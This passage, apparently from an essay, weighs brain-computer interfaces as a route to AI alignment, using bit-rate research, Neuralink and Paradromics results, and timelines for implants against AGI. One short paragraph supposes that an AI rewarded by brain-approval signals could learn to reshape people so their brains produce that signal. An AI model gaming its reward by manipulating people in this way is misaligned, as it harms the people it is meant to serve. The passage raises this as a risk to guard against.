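Sixteen researchers and specialists compared ideas of all these kinds at a two-hour meeting, summarised in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. They generally expected the ideas that would help alignment most to take the longest and be the least feasible. The exception was "cyborgism", which includes integrating human and AI thinking and so comes closest to merger. They thought it would be slow and difficult to develop, and might not help alignment much even if it succeeded. These were quick rankings by a small group, but they are consistent with the arguments above.

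Despite these objections, enhancement could still make people more capable, but its effect on safety depends on who gets it and what they do with it. The workshop summary suggests that a technology that adds more to AI's capabilities than to alignment should perhaps not count as an alignment approach.

The proposal to use BCIs to collect data for AI holds up best. It only requires reading brain activity, and a limited number of volunteers could provide the recordings. Nobody would have to keep up with an AI in real time or connect their brain to one. AI systems learn about people mostly from what they write and do, which captures only a small part of what they think and value. Participants in the workshop suggested training AI on brain recordings labelled with the values they reflect, or using people's reactions to hypothetical actions as a reward signal.

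Better data alone would not be enough. Russell notes that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learned to change people's preferences so that they would click more. An AI designed to maximise a pattern of approval in the brain could similarly learn to change people so that their brains produced the pattern more often, and researchers would still need a way to prevent this.

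## Would a faster link help, and could it come in time?

Musk's plan also depends on two factual claims, that the slow link between brain and computer is what holds people back and that engineers can speed it up before superintelligence arrives. The evidence is against both, more strongly on the timing.

Before Neuralink existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that sending more data into the brain would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless engineers also upgraded the neural machinery that makes sense of it. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is dedicated to extracting meaning from them. Because the machinery that needs upgrading includes almost the whole brain, Bostrom said the upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", which he equated with human-level AI. Anyone who could build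 that could run it on a computer outside the body, without surgery.

Bostrom also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant more safely by using a computer in the ordinary way. Brain surgery can cause infections and bleeding, and electrodes can move. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory for words.

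Advocates have a decent answer to the point about the prosthesis. Engineers might learn to extend some parts of thought long before others, and for a while a person with a machine would beat either alone, as chess players with computers once did. Besides, the retina carries information into the brain, and Musk complains mostly about how slowly people can get information out of it.

### Ten bits per second

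In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed most of a century of measurements and concluded that people output information at about 10 bits per second in almost everything they do.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In Twenty Questions, twenty good questions can single out one item from about a million (2²⁰), so a player who thinks of an item in a few seconds produces about 20 bits in that time. To find the rate for other tasks, Zheng and Meister work out how many different things the person could have done in the time, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

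They also account for how predictable English is. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A random letter would carry almost five bits, but English is so easy to guess that each character carries only about one. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

| Task | What the person gets through | Bits per second |
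|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 characters a second, about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Speaking English at 160 words a minute | about 13 characters a second, about 1 bit each | 13 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | one of 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | one of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

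Slow fingers might explain the typing figure, but they can't explain the cube result. The record-holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in a little over seven seconds. If his hands had been the bottleneck, studying the cube should have taken far less time than turning it. Zheng had expected professional video game players to do better, since their fingers move so fast that they blur on film. She told The New York Times (2024) that their rate was also 10 bits per second, because they have fewer keys to choose from.

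Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life that speech is too slow to convey. People have one thought at a time, but any one of about a thousand could come in the next second, and it feels as though all of them could come at once. Even chess grandmasters consider their possible moves in sequence, although a player who could examine them all in parallel would have an enormous advantage. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk, with an implant, would communicate at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who did not work on the paper, agrees in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

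This supports half of Musk's argument, that people are as slow as he fears and machines need not be. Zheng and Meister expect engineers to rebuild the roads one day for vehicles that process thousands of bits per second, and they say people should then keep off them, as snails should keep off motorways. But a faster link will not make people faster if the limit is in their thinking.

### How solid is the limit?

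The figure of 10 is rough. Zheng and Meister's own list runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading and recognising objects near the top. It also gives 39 for speech, three times the figure in the table. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper comparing animal communication with human speech, explains that speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. Words are probably the better measure for a person telling an AI what they want. Even 50 bits per second would be only five times the figure of 10, and Musk hopes to increase human output at least a thousandfold.

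Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times, and he and Andrew Pruszynski have since made the same argument in print. The objection matters to anyone designing a robotic leg, but it does little to support Musk, who wants to carry intentions and ideas. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found Zheng and Meister's case "pretty airtight".

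In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) doubts that links will speed people up very much but raises an objection that could help Musk's case more. All these measurements come from people using natural bodies on fixed tasks, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never leaves the head. Jiang says the size of this stream "remains an empirical question". The memory contests are only indirect evidence against it.

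Jiang's reason for doubt is that the brain evolved to run a body, and its timing seems to fit that body. Mammal brains differ in volume by several thousandfold, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that muscles work at about the same speed in all mammals, so the brain's commands have to arrive on about the same schedule. A brain that evolved to control hands and a tongue had no obvious use for forming intentions a thousand times faster than either could move. This argument is plausible but unproven, and an experiment with a good enough implant could overturn it.

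A 1,000-word note holds about 5,000 bits by Zheng and Meister's method. An average typist, at 51 words a minute, needs about 20 minutes to type it, a very fast typist needs eight, and someone dictating it needs six. A link with a speed of one megabit (a million bits) per second would send it in five milliseconds.

Suppose an average typist writing a note spends half an hour deciding what to say and 20 minutes typing it. Dictation would cut the total from 50 minutes to 36, and an instantaneous link would cut it to 30, six minutes less than dictation. Musk would need the implant to shorten the half hour of deciding what to say as well, and a link alone can't do that.

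### What the implant makers measure

Neuralink's implant already transmits about a megabit of neural data per second, far more than the tens of bits under discussion here. But that data is a record of electrical activity near the electrodes, and very little of it is anything the user means to express.

Jiang separates three quantities that people often group together as bandwidth. The first is the interface's physical capacity, which depends on things like the number of electrodes. The second is the smaller amount of information about brain activity that software can extract. The third, smaller still, is the amount that the person recognises, confirms and endorses. A speech implant might detect a word that its user is reading silently, trying to suppress, or weighing against others. Better recording detects more of these words, so the user has more to accept or reject.

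Paradromics, an American competitor of Neuralink, has reported the highest rate so far. Its paper *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, from a device tested in sheep. Researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep, recorded from the part of the brain that handles hearing, and calculated how much the recordings revealed about which tones had been played. To demonstrate the device with text, they assigned each letter a sequence of five tones.

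That is a sensible engineering test, and the device was still performing well ten months after surgery. But the test measures how well an implant can identify a sound that somebody else chose, rather than anything the sheep were trying to communicate. Paradromics says the result is 10 to 20 times the rates in human trials of Neuralink's device and of BrainGate, a long-running academic project. That implies that people in those trials reached roughly 10 to 20 bits per second. When a user expresses 10 bits per second, Neuralink's implant transmits about 100,000 bits for each of them.

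Matt Angle, the founder of Paradromics, largely accepts that thought is slow, and the company can justify its hardware without disputing this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number is only a few characters long. Similarly, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover a very short message. A 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959 could then send everything the person wanted to do.

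Angle's other argument is about experience. He calculates that describing the posture of 14 major joint groups, with ten positions each, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. He treats every position as equally likely at every moment, so the figure would be the same for someone asleep. Still, he is right that a paralysed person may want to swing a golf club rather than just order a robot to do it, and that hearing a description of a face is a poor substitute for seeing it. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* also makes the case for designing implants around what people feel as well as the tasks they complete.

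These are good reasons to build high-capacity implants for patients, but they don't support the argument for merging with AI. Angle writes that if thought is the bottleneck, the "best candidate for replacement may be—our thinking", which brings us back to Bostrom's prosthesis.

People who cannot speak or move have the most to gain from a faster link. Zheng and Meister cite one implant that turned imagined handwriting into 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. Either could transform such a person's life, but a healthy person can already dictate. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, finds that voice-to-text tools are approaching the natural limit of speech, which it estimates at about 20 bits per second. To go further, people would have to use a new channel, such as a neural interface,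 or pack more of what they intend into each word.

AI itself can help people say more in fewer words. As Jiang notes, a short sentence can convey a lot because the speaker and listener already share so much context. An assistant that knows its user's work therefore needs less explanation than a stranger would. Musk worries that a superintelligence would find talking to people like talking to a tree, but people can answer questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of a million, so a very intelligent AI that wanted to help could learn a good deal from a slow talker by choosing its questions well.

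### The timetable

In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use a brain interface in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. That meant roughly 2025 to 2027.

Neuralink has made progress since then. In 2019 it presented a design with 3,072 electrodes, which it had tested in rats. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive one of its implants. Vance's LIFE story describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. He had previously worked a computer with a stick in his mouth, but after the surgery he could move a cursor by thinking about it.

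His implant had 1,024 electrodes, a third as many as the 2019 design. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, or roughly 100 million for each electrode. An electrode can pick up signals from more than one neuron, and nobody knows how many neurons a merger would need to cover, but the implant is far from a whole-brain link.

By November 2026 more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies. That month the company said the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that a company needs before it can ask to sell a device (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end. The implant remains experimental.

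Healthy users are further off. Musk said in 2024 that they could follow once thousands of patients had used the device for years. If the number of recipients doubled every year from 30, it would approach 1,000 at the end of 2031. Reaching thousands, and then years of use, would take longer, which suggests the mid-2030s at the earliest. Neuralink could grow faster, but a serious injury to a patient could stop it for a long time.

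The trials so far have also focused on reading the brain, but a merger needs a device that can write to it too. In September 2026 Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* listed active studies of device control and of speech, but the study that would write to the brain, to restore some vision to people with severe impairment, was still "upcoming". Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on implants in the eye, every recipient was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware. Neuralink's approach is different and may do better, but producing a picture is much simpler than inserting a thought. Jiang argues that a skill such as playing the piano could not simply be uploaded, because it depends on the particular hands, muscles and senses that learned it. He leaves open whether a device could ever write in facts or concepts.

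A different kind of hardware might change the schedule. On 17 November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made from living neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes cells grown outside the body and laid on the surface of the brain, where they grow into it. Cameras or electrodes would read them, and light would write to them. This is closer to Banks's lace than anything Neuralink has put in a patient, but a patent doesn't show that anyone can make it work. Devices that need no surgery could reach healthy people sooner, but Angle's speed camera comparison suggests they would struggle to record enough detail. Angle has a commercial interest here, since he sells implants.

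The forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He means, roughly, an AI that can do the mental work an ordinary person can. That is some way short of superintelligence, and Legg helps to run a company that is trying to build it. But even if his forecast is five years too early, AI would still reach that point before healthy people were likely to have implants, let alone implants that can write to the brain.

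Advocates reply that AI will speed up BCI research too, and it probably will. Decoding brain signals is largely a software problem, and AI could also help design electrodes, materials and experiments. But it can't do much to shorten the wait to learn whether an implant is safe after five years in somebody's head. Most AI experiments run on computers and involve no such wait, so AI should speed up AI research more.

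If engineers need a superintelligence to design the link, the link will arrive after the thing it was supposed to protect people from. The reply works only if there is a long period in which AI is good enough to transform neuroscience but not yet dangerous. Governments could try to create such a period by holding AI at that level while the implants caught up, but Musk's case starts from the belief that nobody will hold AI back.
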